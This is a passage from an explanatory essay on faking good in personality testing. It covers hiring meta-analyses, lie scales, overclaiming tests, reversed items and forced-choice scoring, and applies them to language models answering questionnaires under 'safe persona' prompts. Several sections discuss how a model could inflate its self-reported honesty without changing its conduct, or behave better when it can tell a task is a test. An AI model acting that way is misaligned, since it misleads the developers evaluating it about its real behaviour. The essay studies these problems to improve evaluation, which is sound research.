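| Employees and hired applicants in four samples (Jeong and colleagues) | .28 | .08 |

If an applicant scores one standard deviation above average, an employer would expect her performance to be .27 standard deviations above average with a correlation of .27, but only .12 with a correlation of .12. Neither correlation helps much in judging a single person, but a company that hires thousands of people might notice the difference.

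The job-at-stake figures from Loy and colleagues are almost the same in matched and unmatched studies. The low-stakes figures differ more, so the estimated loss ranges from about a quarter to more than half. Tett and Christiansen, who worked on this meta-analysis, have long argued that faking is harmful, so it helps that a different team reached a similar conclusion.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2025) compared honest and motivated answers in 80 paired samples, 25 of them with real applicants. Depending on the trait, tests kept 64% to 72% of their predictive validity when people had a reason to fake. Validity fell most for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits applicants inflate most.

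Speer and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the skill argument. If presenting well on a test is a job skill, faking should do less harm where managing impressions matters more, and it should do little harm to predictions of managers' ratings. They found a loss of validity in both cases. The tests generally remained useful, however, so the results don't support the most pessimistic view of faking either. The best single estimate is probably that faking reduces validity by about a third, though the estimates for real applicants still rest on few studies.

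### What people can do and what they will do

Even if Hogan is right that people who present well on a test can also do so at work, they may not keep it up. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) distinguished *maximum* performance, which shows what people can do, from *typical* performance, which shows what they will do day to day. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list three conditions that bring out maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to stay focused. Most situations fall between the two extremes.

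This happens because almost everyone tries hard under these conditions, so the remaining differences come mainly from ability. On an ordinary day, people also differ in how hard they choose to try. Klehe and Anderson tested this by having 138 students look up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. They deliberately made the task tedious, and eight other students gave up before the end. Under maximum conditions, the students put in more effort, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on differences in effort, as the theory predicts.

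An applicant fills in a personality questionnaire under similar conditions. He knows the employer will look at the result, he wants to do well, and he can finish in less than an hour. A trial day with the manager watching has the same weakness. A wedding planner might answer every email within minutes that day and then, once hired, let them pile up for a week. He has shown that he can be conscientious, but the employer wanted to know whether he usually is.

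### What the two positions predict for a safe persona

Suppose a developer tests an AI coding assistant with and without the prompt "You are honest and cautious." The prompt raises the assistant's rating of its own honesty from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 5. Without the prompt, the assistant admits its mistakes in 60 of 100 tasks. If self-presentation carries over into conduct, as Hogan's theory suggests, the prompt should also raise that number, perhaps to 80. If the prompt changes only how the assistant describes itself, the number should stay near 60. Experiments that assign a persona and then measure behaviour can distinguish these outcomes.

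We can't infer which to expect from the hiring studies, because they compare applicants with each other. A correlation of .12 means that applicants who score higher perform slightly better on average. It doesn't show whether a particular applicant would work more carefully after describing himself as more careful. Similarly, models that rate themselves as more honest could be more honest than other models even if a persona prompt had no effect on any of them. A prompt could also make every model behave better while their self-ratings remained useless for choosing between them.

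We might also expect more carry-over in a model than in a person. An applicant has finished the questionnaire by the time he starts work, but a developer can keep the persona prompt in place throughout the task, where it continues to influence what the model writes. The assistant might then admit more mistakes simply because it is following an instruction to be honest, without any social skill in Hogan's sense. To find out whether the questionnaire had any effect of its own, the developer could give the model the same tasks with the same prompt but no questionnaire beforehand.

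Tett and Simonet's objection to supervisors' ratings also applies here. If people judge the assistant by how honest it sounds, a persona prompt could improve its ratings without changing how often it admits a mistake. It would be safer to plant known errors in the tasks and count how many the assistant reports.

Even a clear improvement on that count might reflect maximum performance, because the prompt tells the model how to behave, the tasks may be short, and the model may be able to tell that they are a test. A model doesn't get bored as the students did, so differences in effort may not explain why its behaviour later gets worse, if it does. But researchers can still vary the same conditions by making the task longer, removing signs of a test and placing the honesty instruction far back in the conversation. If the assistant admits 80 out of 100 mistakes in short exercises but only 60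 in long, ordinary projects, the figure from the short exercises is a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

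## Lie scales, overclaiming tests and reversed items

Researchers can give people the same questionnaire twice and compare the answers, but an employer or clinician usually has one completed form and must decide whether to believe it. Test designers have therefore long included items whose only purpose is to show how someone is answering. The oldest kind relies on faults that almost everyone has, so it works poorly on language models. Reversed items, which describe the opposite of a trait, work much better on models, but they expose a problem other than faking good.

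### How a lie scale works

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental illness. Its L ("lie") scale consists of 15 statements that describe small faults, such as getting angry sometimes or putting off until tomorrow what one ought to do today. Each "false" answer scores one point. A person who denies one or two of these faults may simply be even-tempered or prompt, but denying a dozen means claiming a combination of virtues so rare that the self-description is more likely to be untrue.

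Shrewd respondents can see the purpose of such statements, so the MMPI also has a subtler K scale. Its designers compared psychiatric patients whose answers looked normal with people who had no psychiatric diagnosis, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. A high K score suggests defensiveness. The traditional scoring rules add a fraction of the K score to several illness scales, on the assumption that a defensive patient has hidden some symptoms.

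Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe wanted a scale that had nothing to do with illness. Staff and graduate students in their department at Ohio State University judged 50 candidate statements and largely agreed on the socially desirable answer to 47 of them. Crowne and Marlowe kept the 33 that best separated high scorers from low scorers and published the scale in 1960. Respondents earn a point for agreeing that "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" and another for denying that they sometimes like to gossip. Crowne and Marlowe thought high scorers had a need for approval, a broader idea than lying.

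Paulhus's inventory measures self-deception and impression management separately, with 20 statements for each. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and only the two most extreme ratings in the flattering direction earn a point. For example, "I am a completely rational person" earns a point only if rated 6 or 7. In each set, half the statements earn the point for agreement and half for disagreement, so someone who agrees with everything gets a middling score.

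### Why many researchers stopped trusting lie scales

A nurse who admits her mistakes and doesn't gossip will answer Crowne and Marlowe's statements honestly and get the same score as someone who lied. If many people are like her, a lie scale partly measures virtue.

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa tested this in 1983 by comparing people's self-descriptions with their spouses' descriptions of them. If lie scales detect distortion, correcting for them should make the two descriptions agree more. It generally didn't, and often made them agree less. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales measure real traits more than a style of answering. Reinout de Vries, Ingo Zettler and Benjamin Hilbig (2014) went further and interpreted impression management scores as an expression of honesty-humility, the trait that HEXACO adds to the Big Five. When little is at stake, honest people may therefore score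 highest on a scale meant to detect dishonesty.

Correcting for a lie scale could hardly have improved predictions much anyway. Suppose we remove from a personality score everything that the lie scale can predict. If the personality score correlates with job performance at *r<sub>xy</sub>* and with the lie scale at *r<sub>xs</sub>*, and the lie scale correlates with performance at *r<sub>sy</sub>*, the corrected score correlates with performance at

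$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{sy}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{xs}^2}}$$

Suppose a personality score correlates .20 with performance and .30 with a lie scale. If the lie scale is unrelated to performance, as Ones and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, correcting the personality score for the lie scale raises its correlation with performance from .20 to .21. If the lie scale also measures a little real conscientiousness and correlates .10 with performance, the correction lowers the correlation to .18.

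Lisa Lanz, Isabel Thielmann and Fabiola Gerpott (2022) pooled studies in which people filled in a social desirability scale and also played games for money, in which they could be more or less generous to others. The scores had little relation to how generous people were. If most high scorers were as good as they claimed, they should have been more generous than low scorers, and if most were faking, they would probably have been less generous. A mixture of the two could produce a correlation near zero, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions about any individual from such a score.

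Lie scales are better for comparing conditions than for judging individuals. Paulhus found that impression management scores rose when people answered in public, so a rise in a group's average can show that its members are trying to impress someone. But an employer who sees an applicant's score of 14 out of 20 has no earlier score to compare it with. Applicants can also get past a lie scale by admitting a few faults, much as Ehrenreich tried to do. The scale can also miss an applicant who exaggerates only what the job requires, because she has no reason to claim that she never gossips.

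### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Overclaiming tests ask about knowledge rather than virtue. The best-known one, which Paulhus and colleagues published in 2003, asks respondents how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, one in five of which is invented. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gives the example "choraline", which some people claim to recognise because it sounds like chlorine. Because the term is invented, the tester can identify a false claim without knowing anything about the person.

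The scoring separates knowledge from a readiness to claim it. Suppose Anna claims to know 84 of the 120 real terms (70%) and 6 of the 30 invented ones (20%). Ben claims 102 of the real terms (85%) and 15 of the invented ones (50%). A simple measure of knowledge is the difference between the two percentages, and a simple measure of overclaiming is their average:

| | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Knowledge | Overclaiming |
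|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 20% | 50 | 45 |
| Ben | 85% | 50% | 35 | 67.5 |

Ben claims to know more than Anna and probably knows less.

Researchers disagree about whether people like Ben also fake on personality questionnaires. Mark Bing and colleagues reported in 2011 that personality scores predicted performance better when overclaiming was taken into account. But Steven Ludeke and Guido Makransky (2016) found in a large community sample that overclaiming was not related to other signs of misrepresentation, as it should have been if the test worked. People can claim an invented term innocently, because they are answering carelessly or because they have read widely and half remember something similar.

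Speed gave Paulhus's questionnaire to GPT-3.5 in June 2023. The model made no false claims on either of two occasions, and she dropped the test. She had hoped it would measure hallucination, models' tendency to invent facts, which GPT-3.5 certainly had. Rating familiarity with a word is evidently a different task from answering a question that assumes the word is real. The questionnaire was also old enough that its invented terms could have been in GPT-3.5's training data, although Speed thought her materials were obscure enough to make this a minor worry.

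*PhantomBench* (2026) solves the second problem by inventing terms. It combines words or parts of words from real concepts and discards any combination that appears in a web-scale collection of text. It then asks models about the rest, in prompts of varying difficulty, to see whether they decline to answer. The method works for any subject, and testers can produce fresh terms whenever the old ones become known.

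A model that confidently explains an invented term may just be continuing the text plausibly rather than trying to look clever. The reason doesn't matter much for testing a safe persona, because safe-persona prompts often include an instruction to admit ignorance, and an overclaiming test measures whether the model follows it. A developer could ask about 200 invented terms with and without the prompt and count how many the model explains each time. The test would also need real terms, because a prompt that made the model deny knowing anything would get a perfect score on the invented ones.

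### Lie scales given to language models

Many lie items have no sensible answer for a language model because they ask about things it doesn't have, such as a childhood, colleagues or a temper. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gave models Crowne and Marlowe's scale, but dropped 17 of the 33 statements because they described emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions that don't apply to a model. Other projects have used lie scales from the Eysenck personality questionnaires. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023) included the 21-item version in a set of 13 psychological tests for models, and *The Personality Trap* used a six-item version in its experiments with personas.

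A chatbot that denies sometimes driving faster than the speed limit is telling the truth, but it scores a point for impression management on Paulhus's inventory. Statements that do apply to models can be just as misleading. A person who claims always to admit mistakes is probably exaggerating, because nearly everyone sometimes fails to. But developers train models to admit mistakes, and a safe persona prompt may tell them to do so again. The claim might be true of one model and badly wrong for another, and we can't tell which is more likely because models don't nearly all share this fault.

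Speed's tests of GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023 produced confusing scores. She gave the model Paulhus's inventory several times, along with a self-esteem questionnaire that has its own eight-item lie scale. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people usually do on impression management and lower on self-deception. Twice it claimed at least three of the eight improbable virtues on the lie scale, enough that a human respondent would have to start again. But on the day it claimed four, its highest count, its impression management score was not especially high.

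She also gave GPT-3.5 the second edition of the MMPI once, and it got the lowest possible L and K scores. In a person, such a low L score would suggest a willingness to admit faults. GPT-3.5 more likely scored low because it answered "true" to 77% of the questionnaire. All the L items and nearly all the K items give the point for "false", so a respondent who agrees with almost everything scores low on both scales and appears frank.

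It is also unclear whose honesty these scales were measuring. Speed had to ask the model to pretend it was not an AI to get any answers. When she asked what it was doing, GPT-3.5 sometimes described a persona based on positive human traits. If the model was answering as an imaginary person with few faults, its denials of faults could have been true of that person.

The MMPI also has a check that needs no life history. Its inconsistency scale compares answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite content and counts the contradictions. *MindShift* (2025) gave the MMPI to language models and used this scale to screen them. Models below the usual human cutoff for an invalid profile had respectable reliability, with most alphas around .8, while results from models above it were untrustworthy. The scale is useful for discarding bad data, but a model that fakes consistently would pass it and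 would also have a high alpha. Alpha also measures whether answers fit together, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.

### Checking claims against a model's record

A lie scale for models would have to replace the faults all humans share with something the model has demonstrably done. Cacioli (2026) takes this approach in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, but applies it to a model's confidence in its answers, not its character. He gave 20 models 524 problems in areas such as learning, attention and social understanding. After each answer, the model had to decide whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right.

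Cacioli's version of the L scale is the share of a model's wrong answers that it keeps, and his version of K is the share of wrong answers it bets on. A model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers fails, because keeping an answer is then almost no evidence that the answer is right. A model also fails if it withdraws too many correct answers, or withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones. The four models that failed were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a Qwen reasoning model.

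He then found that the models that passed were only slightly more likely to keep an answer when it was correct, with an average correlation of .18. The average for the four that failed was −.20, almost entirely because of DeepSeek-R1, which tended to withdraw correct answers and keep wrong ones (−.80). The other three were close to zero, as expected from models whose decisions carried no information.

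The screening catches extreme cases more reliably than uninformative ones. An artificial respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random passed Cacioli's test, even though random decisions don't indicate which answers are correct. The screening also gave inconsistent verdicts for 12 of the 20 models, depending on whether they made their decisions before or after answering. Cacioli treats his cutoffs as provisional because he derived them partly from these same 20 models.

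The same approach could work for a safe persona. If a coding assistant reports only 60 of 100 planted mistakes but agrees that it always admits mistakes, we know the claim is false and overstates its reporting rate by 40 percentage points.

But by then the developer has little use for a lie scale. Employers use lie scales because they can't watch an applicant make 100 mistakes before hiring her, whereas developers can do almost that with a model. The 60 reported mistakes are more informative than any score for lying. Comparing claims with records is still worthwhile if it shows which kinds of self-description a developer can rely on.

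### Response bias and reversed items

GPT-3.5's answers to the MMPI suggest a simpler problem than faking. A model can tend to answer "true" or choose high ratings whatever the statement. Reversed items reveal this tendency because they pair statements that should get opposite answers. A conscientious person, for example, should agree with "Am always prepared" and disagree with "Leave my belongings around". If a model rates both 4 out of 5, its answers don't clearly indicate high or low conscientiousness.

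Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found this pattern in three models on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. After the usual reverse-scoring, they subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the other items. The difference averaged close to zero in a sample of about a million people, but was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was within the human range, though higher than that of 89% of people.

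Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use an equation to separate the trait from this response bias. A respondent's rating of an item, *x*, is

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \text{error}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait and *b* is the response bias. The value of *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. A high level of the trait therefore raises ratings of ordinary items and lowers ratings of reversed ones, while a tendency to agree raises both. The errors roughly cancel out over many items.

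Suppose a model answers a conscientiousness questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, so that the midpoint is 3. Its average rating is 4.2 for ordinary items and 3.4 for reversed items, before any reversing of scores. Half the difference between the averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

$$\theta = 3 + \frac{4.2 - 3.4}{2} = 3.4 \qquad b = \frac{4.2 + 3.4}{2} - 3 = 0.8$$

The model is slightly above the midpoint on conscientiousness and tends strongly to agree. A questionnaire without reversed items would have put its conscientiousness at 4.2. The example is plausible, because the difference that Sühr and colleagues calculated is twice *b*, so their figure of 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 means a bias of 0.75.

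Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with ordinary neuroticism items, such as "I worry about things", tended to agree less with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". The correlation between average agreement with the two kinds of item was −.82. Across models it was +.68, so models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other as well.

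Under their equation, response bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation between respondents, where *r* is that correlation. For neuroticism, this gives (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people and (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Five small models gave every item the same number, but the correlations were still .55 or higher when the researchers excluded those models.

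These percentages describe differences *between* models, so they don't mean that bias determines 81–90% of a typical answer. If every developer trains its models towards much the same helpful assistant, the models' traits will differ little, and even a modest bias can account for most of the remaining differences. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) supports this interpretation. It tested 244 models and found that differences between them made up only 3% of the total variation in Big Five scores.

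The result may also be less severe for the models people use most. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias on average across the personality and risk tests, though still more than the average person. Meyer and colleagues also showed these ten only one item at a time, which had kept GPT-4's answers fairly neutral in the experiments by Salecha and colleagues. The proprietary models might therefore show clearer traits on a full questionnaire, although bias persisted when the researchers showed the open models earlier items.

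Response bias can make a bad measure look dependable. If a model agrees with everything, its answers to ten unreversed items will match, just as they would if it had a strong trait. Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. Where few or no items were reversed, alpha was between .85 and .96 for models. Where about half were reversed, the average correlation between items fell to around zero, and some alphas were negative. The higher the proportion of reversed items, the less consistent the models looked, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 for people. So high alphas like those Contreras found are not enough to show that a questionnaire measures a trait.

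Tests of behaviour can have the same flaw. In some tasks, a model chooses between a safe bet and a risky one, labelled A and B. If the risky bet is always B, a model that prefers the letter B will seem to prefer risk. Swapping the labels on half the trials is an easy fix, and it would be just as sensible in a test of whether a model chooses honest or cautious actions.

### Why reversed items miss faking good

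Someone who fakes good reads each statement and picks the flattering answer. She agrees that she is always prepared and disagrees that she leaves her belongings around, exactly as a very conscientious person would. The equation then assigns her faking to the trait and finds no bias at all. The same happens with a model, as three invented sets of answers show:

| | Ordinary items | Reversed items | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
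|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0 |
| The same model agreeing too readily | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| The same model faking good | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0 |

Reversed items recover the original score of 3.4 when the model agrees too readily, but they don't correct for faking good, which looks like an improvement in the model's character. A persona prompt that changed only the model's self-description would produce the same apparent improvement.

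Models can identify which answers are flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the social desirability of 100 IPIP statements, and their average ratings correlated at .993. Forced-choice questionnaires are designed to make this ability less useful by offering choices between statements that are about equally flattering.

Meyer and colleagues make the same point about the limits of their method. They also doubt that the bias they found is flattery, because some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. A general habit of pleasing the user should have pushed them all the same way.

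Removing the bias probably still leaves some socially desirable answering in the scores. Zierahn and colleagues found that models' scores shifted towards socially desirable traits after developers trained them to follow instructions. Scores on four of the Big Five traits also became almost indistinguishable, correlating at .92 or higher. These scores may mostly reflect how closely a model matches a single picture of a good assistant. But training may also have made the models behave better, and a questionnaire can't show how much of the shift reflects better behaviour, however its items are arranged.

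### Whether a model has an honest answer to distort

Psychologists assume that a person has an honest answer to each question, even if they can't find out what it is. We need evidence before assuming the same of a model. If its rating of "Am always prepared" changes whenever we rearrange the questionnaire, there may be no particular answer for a persona prompt to distort.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, looked for such changes in 25 open models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Their test, PERSIST, presents a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about manipulative and callous traits, with the questions in 250 different orders. It also rewords each question in 100 ways and varies the persona. In most of these experiments, the researchers removed the randomness from the models' output so that differences would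 come from these changes.

Changing only the order of the questions could shift scores substantially. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a typical spread of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Replacing human-centred items with ones written for language models made no clear difference. Letting models reason before answering generally made their ratings vary more, apparently because they produced different justifications each time.

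A whole trait score can vary less than the 0.3 spread for single questions. If nine conscientiousness items each vary by 0.3 independently, their average varies by only 0.3/√9 = 0.1. The real figure could be higher, because one early answer may influence several later ones. Tosato and colleagues point out that large models' scores were also more extreme. This may partly explain why they were steadier, since a model that already answers 5 to most flattering items has little room to vary.

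Persona prompts changed how much the models' answers varied, as well as their averages. Models gave steadier answers when playing a Buddhist monk than as the ordinary assistant, and more variable ones when playing a person with schizophrenia. A safe persona might produce more consistent questionnaire answers simply because the prompt gives the model more to base them on.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. The researchers gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times in English and five times in Chinese, and repeated answers were very similar. They then trained a program on some of the runs to identify which model had produced a new run. It was right about 81–84% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When trained on one language and tested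 on the other, it was right up to 78% of the time.

The two experiments measured different kinds of stability. Shao and colleagues kept the instructions and wording the same within each language and sent each item as a separate request, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. PERSIST deliberately changed the order and wording. A model can give nearly the same answers each time in one setup and still answer differently in another. Shao and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried a second version of their instructions. GPT-5.4's scores changed little, while some other models' scores changed more. However, the two versions ran about two months apart, and the developers may have updated the models in between.

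Recognising a model by its answers doesn't show that it has a personality. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias was itself stable within a model, particularly across similar questionnaires, so a tendency to choose 4 could help to identify it. A tendency to leave items unanswered could help too. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no valid answer to 38% of items even after several attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and the pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the right model at least two-thirds of the time. Small quirks across 157 items can make a model recognisable even if its trait scores are close to those of other models.

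Many models seem to give repeatable answers under fixed conditions, but there is no good reason to call any one set of conditions the honest one. Researchers can still study faking good if they state their baseline. For a persona prompt, the natural baseline is the same model without the prompt, answering the same balanced questionnaire in several orders and wordings. Researchers can then compare the prompt's effect with the variation across those orders and wordings. If a model's conscientiousness score ranges from 4.1 to 4.5 depending on question order, a rise from 4.2 to 4.4 after adding a persona prompt may have nothing to do with the persona.

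## Forced-choice questionnaires

Reversed items can't catch someone who picks the flattering answer every time. Forced-choice questionnaires are designed to prevent this by grouping two or more statements that are about equally flattering. Respondents choose the one that describes them best or rank the statements. This makes it much harder for people and language models to look good in every way at once. It helps less when respondents know which trait the assessor wants, and it can hide a real improvement as well as a faked one.

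### Why the wish to impress can cancel out

Suppose two things attract a respondent to a statement: how well it describes her, *t*, and how good it makes her look, *s*. If *w* is the strength of her wish to impress, the statement's total appeal is *t* + *ws*. On a rating format, a stronger wish to impress raises her rating of every flattering statement. When she has to choose between statements A and B, only the difference in their appeal matters:

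$$(t_A + w s_A) - (t_B + w s_B) = (t_A - t_B) + w(s_A - s_B)$$

If the statements are equally flattering, *s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>* is zero and *w* has no effect. She may badly want the job, but neither answer gives her a better chance of getting it, so she might as well choose the more accurate one.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, by Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji, pairs "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily". Both statements have an average rating of 8.07 on a nine-point scale of social desirability. Imagine a sociable applicant who tends to put off chores. A general wish to impress adds the same amount to both statements, so she still chooses the second. If she is applying to a warehouse manager who wants prompt workers, the amounts differ and so may her choice:

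| | Appeal of "Get chores done right away" | Appeal of "Make friends easily" | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering honestly | 2 | 4 | Friends |
| Trying to look good in general | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Friends |
| Trying to get the warehouse job | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Chores |

*Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response* (Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues, 2021) points out that a statement's desirability seems to depend on the job, and that nobody knows how closely the statements need to match in desirability. An employer could match them for one job, but would then need a new questionnaire for the next.

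People exploit this weakness. Huber and colleagues also told workers to answer forced-choice pairs as an ideal employee would. With closely matched pairs, these workers raised their cooperativeness scores by .76 standard deviations, ambition by .69 and drive by .56. Their scores for sensitivity and social awareness fell by about .2, though drops that small could be due to chance. On the rating format, people raised their scores on all 15 traits.

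*Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016) reports an experiment on vocational interests with 1,559 people. Respondents exaggerated their interest in the kind of work the target job involved. Forced choice reduced exaggeration of other interests, but not of that one.

### Scores with a fixed total

The simplest way to score a forced-choice questionnaire is to give a point to the trait whose statement the respondent chooses in each pair. With 30 pairs, everyone gets 30 points in total. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*, from the Latin *ipse* ("self"), because they compare a person's traits only with one another.

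Suppose Dana's honest ratings would be 5 for conscientiousness and 4 for extraversion, while Eric's would be 3 and 2. Whenever they have to choose between a conscientious statement and an extraverted one, both choose the conscientious one. They get the same scores even though Dana is two points higher on each trait, so an employer can't tell which of them is more conscientious.

A fixed total also distorts the relationships between traits, since a point for one is a point lost for another. If *k* traits vary equally, their average correlation must be

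$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

which is −.25 for five traits. In people, the desirable ends of the Big Five actually correlate positively, at .17 to .43 in the human data that Okada and colleagues use. A fixed total also means that nobody can raise every score by faking, so the average gain across all the scales has to be zero. That zero follows from the scoring and doesn't show that people answered honestly.

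Many forced-choice questionnaires are only partly ipsative. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, call a score *quasi-ipsative* if the total can differ between people and a gain on one trait doesn't necessarily mean a loss on another. They call a questionnaire *normative* only if its options all concern a single trait, which allows ordinary comparisons between people.

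### How Thurstonian scoring works

Thurstonian item response theory, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, tries to recover comparable scores from choices. It treats each choice as evidence about how strongly two statements appealed to the respondent. A statement's appeal is *aθ*, where *θ* is her level of the trait, in standard deviations from average, and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. For the chores statement (conscientiousness, C) against the friends statement (extraversion, E), the difference in appeal is

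$$\eta = \frac{a_C\theta_C - a_E\theta_E}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the probability that she prefers the chores statement is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa)}}$$

The threshold *κ* allows for one statement being more popular than the other. Dividing by √2 keeps the difference on roughly the same scale as the appeal of a single statement.

Rosa is one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness and half a standard deviation below it on extraversion. If *a<sub>C</sub>* = 1.2, *a<sub>E</sub>* = 0.8 and *κ* = 0.3, her *η* is (1.2 + 0.4)/√2 = 1.13, and she has a 70% probability of preferring the chores statement. To score the questionnaire, a program runs this calculation backwards, estimating the trait levels that best explain all her answers.

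Now suppose Sam is one standard deviation higher than Rosa on both traits. His probability is 75%, so this pair barely distinguishes him from her. A pair that sets the chores statement against a reversed one, "Avoid contacts with others", does so much better. Reversing the statement changes the sign of its appeal, so Sam's higher levels on the two traits now push his answer in the same direction:

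| Pair | Rosa prefers "Get chores done right away" | Sam prefers "Get chores done right away" |
|---|---|---|
| Against "Make friends easily" | 70% | 75% |
| Against "Avoid contacts with others" | 57% | 84% |

This agrees with Frick's dissertation research on Thurstonian scoring. The scores still behaved like ipsative ones when every statement described the high end of its trait, but not when the questionnaire mixed ordinary and reversed statements. But the second pair in the table is easy to fake, because avoiding other people has a desirability rating of only 2.17. So the pairs that reveal most about a person's overall level protect least against faking. Frick also developed a model that estimates how easily people can fake each block of statements, which could help designers find the weakest blocks.

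Scoring with item response theory doesn't reliably improve predictions. Martínez and Salgado describe three comparisons with simple scoring, which did better in two of them. Item response theory had slightly higher predictive validity in the third.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree about people

Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019). Overall, scores rose by only .06 standard deviations when people had a reason to impress. They rose less when designers had balanced the statements' desirability, and more for traits relevant to the job.

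Martínez and Salgado combined 82 samples and found some much larger effects. In experiments where the same people answered once honestly and once to impress, conscientiousness scores rose by .49 on quasi-ipsative questionnaires and 1.27 on ipsative ones. The 1.27 comes from only 366 people and includes a correction for measurement error that Cao and Drasgow did not make. Without the correction it is 1.08, which still exceeds the .89 that Viswesvaran and Ones found for ratings.

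One study of an army personality test may explain much of the disagreement, since it supplied more than 120,000 of the people in the 2019 analysis. The supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research, so they may have been trying to impress too. If so, the two groups would score alike however easy the test was to fake. Martínez and Salgado also object that the earlier analysis misclassified some questionnaires and counted people twice if they had answered under both conditions.

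The two results look less contradictory when we break down the average by trait. The table below shows how much higher applicants scored than people with no job at stake, in standard deviations and without the correction. The ratings column averages two earlier meta-analyses.

| Trait | Ratings | Quasi-ipsative forced choice | Ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .34 | .05 | −.37 |
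| Extraversion | .14 | −.09 | .14 |
| Openness | .31 | −.21 | −.09 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | .05 | −.09 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .35 | .15 |

The five quasi-ipsative figures average .03, close to the .06 from 2019. But conscientiousness, which nearly every employer wants, rises almost as much as it does with ratings. We would expect this pattern if applicants give up points on openness to gain them on conscientiousness, and averaging across traits hides it.

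These figures have weaknesses too. The .35 for conscientiousness comes from nine samples with 93,840 people, so a few huge samples probably determine it, much as one huge sample did in the analysis that Martínez and Salgado criticise. In real hiring, conscientiousness rose less on ipsative questionnaires than on quasi-ipsative ones, although Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative ones resist faking best. They had only 912 applicants for the ipsative result. The evidence is too thin to rank the formats confidently.

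Forced choice doesn't always reduce faking. *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad* (Young, 2018) tested a forced-choice measure of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Participants who tried to answer like an ideal applicant could change their scores as much with forced choice as with ratings.

### Less faking without better predictions

If faking harms predictions, a questionnaire that resists faking should predict better when people fake. Huber and colleagues tested this by comparing personality scores with scores on a test of managing emotions and with people's earlier reports of their education and conduct at work. When people answered honestly, ratings and forced choice both had an average predictive validity of .15.

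Telling people to fake raised their forced-choice scores by about .28 standard deviations, roughly a third of the rise in rating scores. Yet faked ratings had a validity of .15, compared with .14 for closely matched forced-choice pairs and .09 for loosely matched ones. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that forced choice preserved more validity.

The faked ratings seem to have had predictive value for a different reason. People differ in how high they score across all traits, and this general tendency accounted for 36% of the variation in honest ratings and 61% in faked ones. Once Huber and colleagues removed it statistically, the validity of the faked ratings fell from .15 to .01. People who could work out what an ideal employee would say scored high on every trait, and that ability had some predictive value. The faked ratings also correlated at .27 with the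 test of managing emotions, which asks people to identify the best response to a situation.

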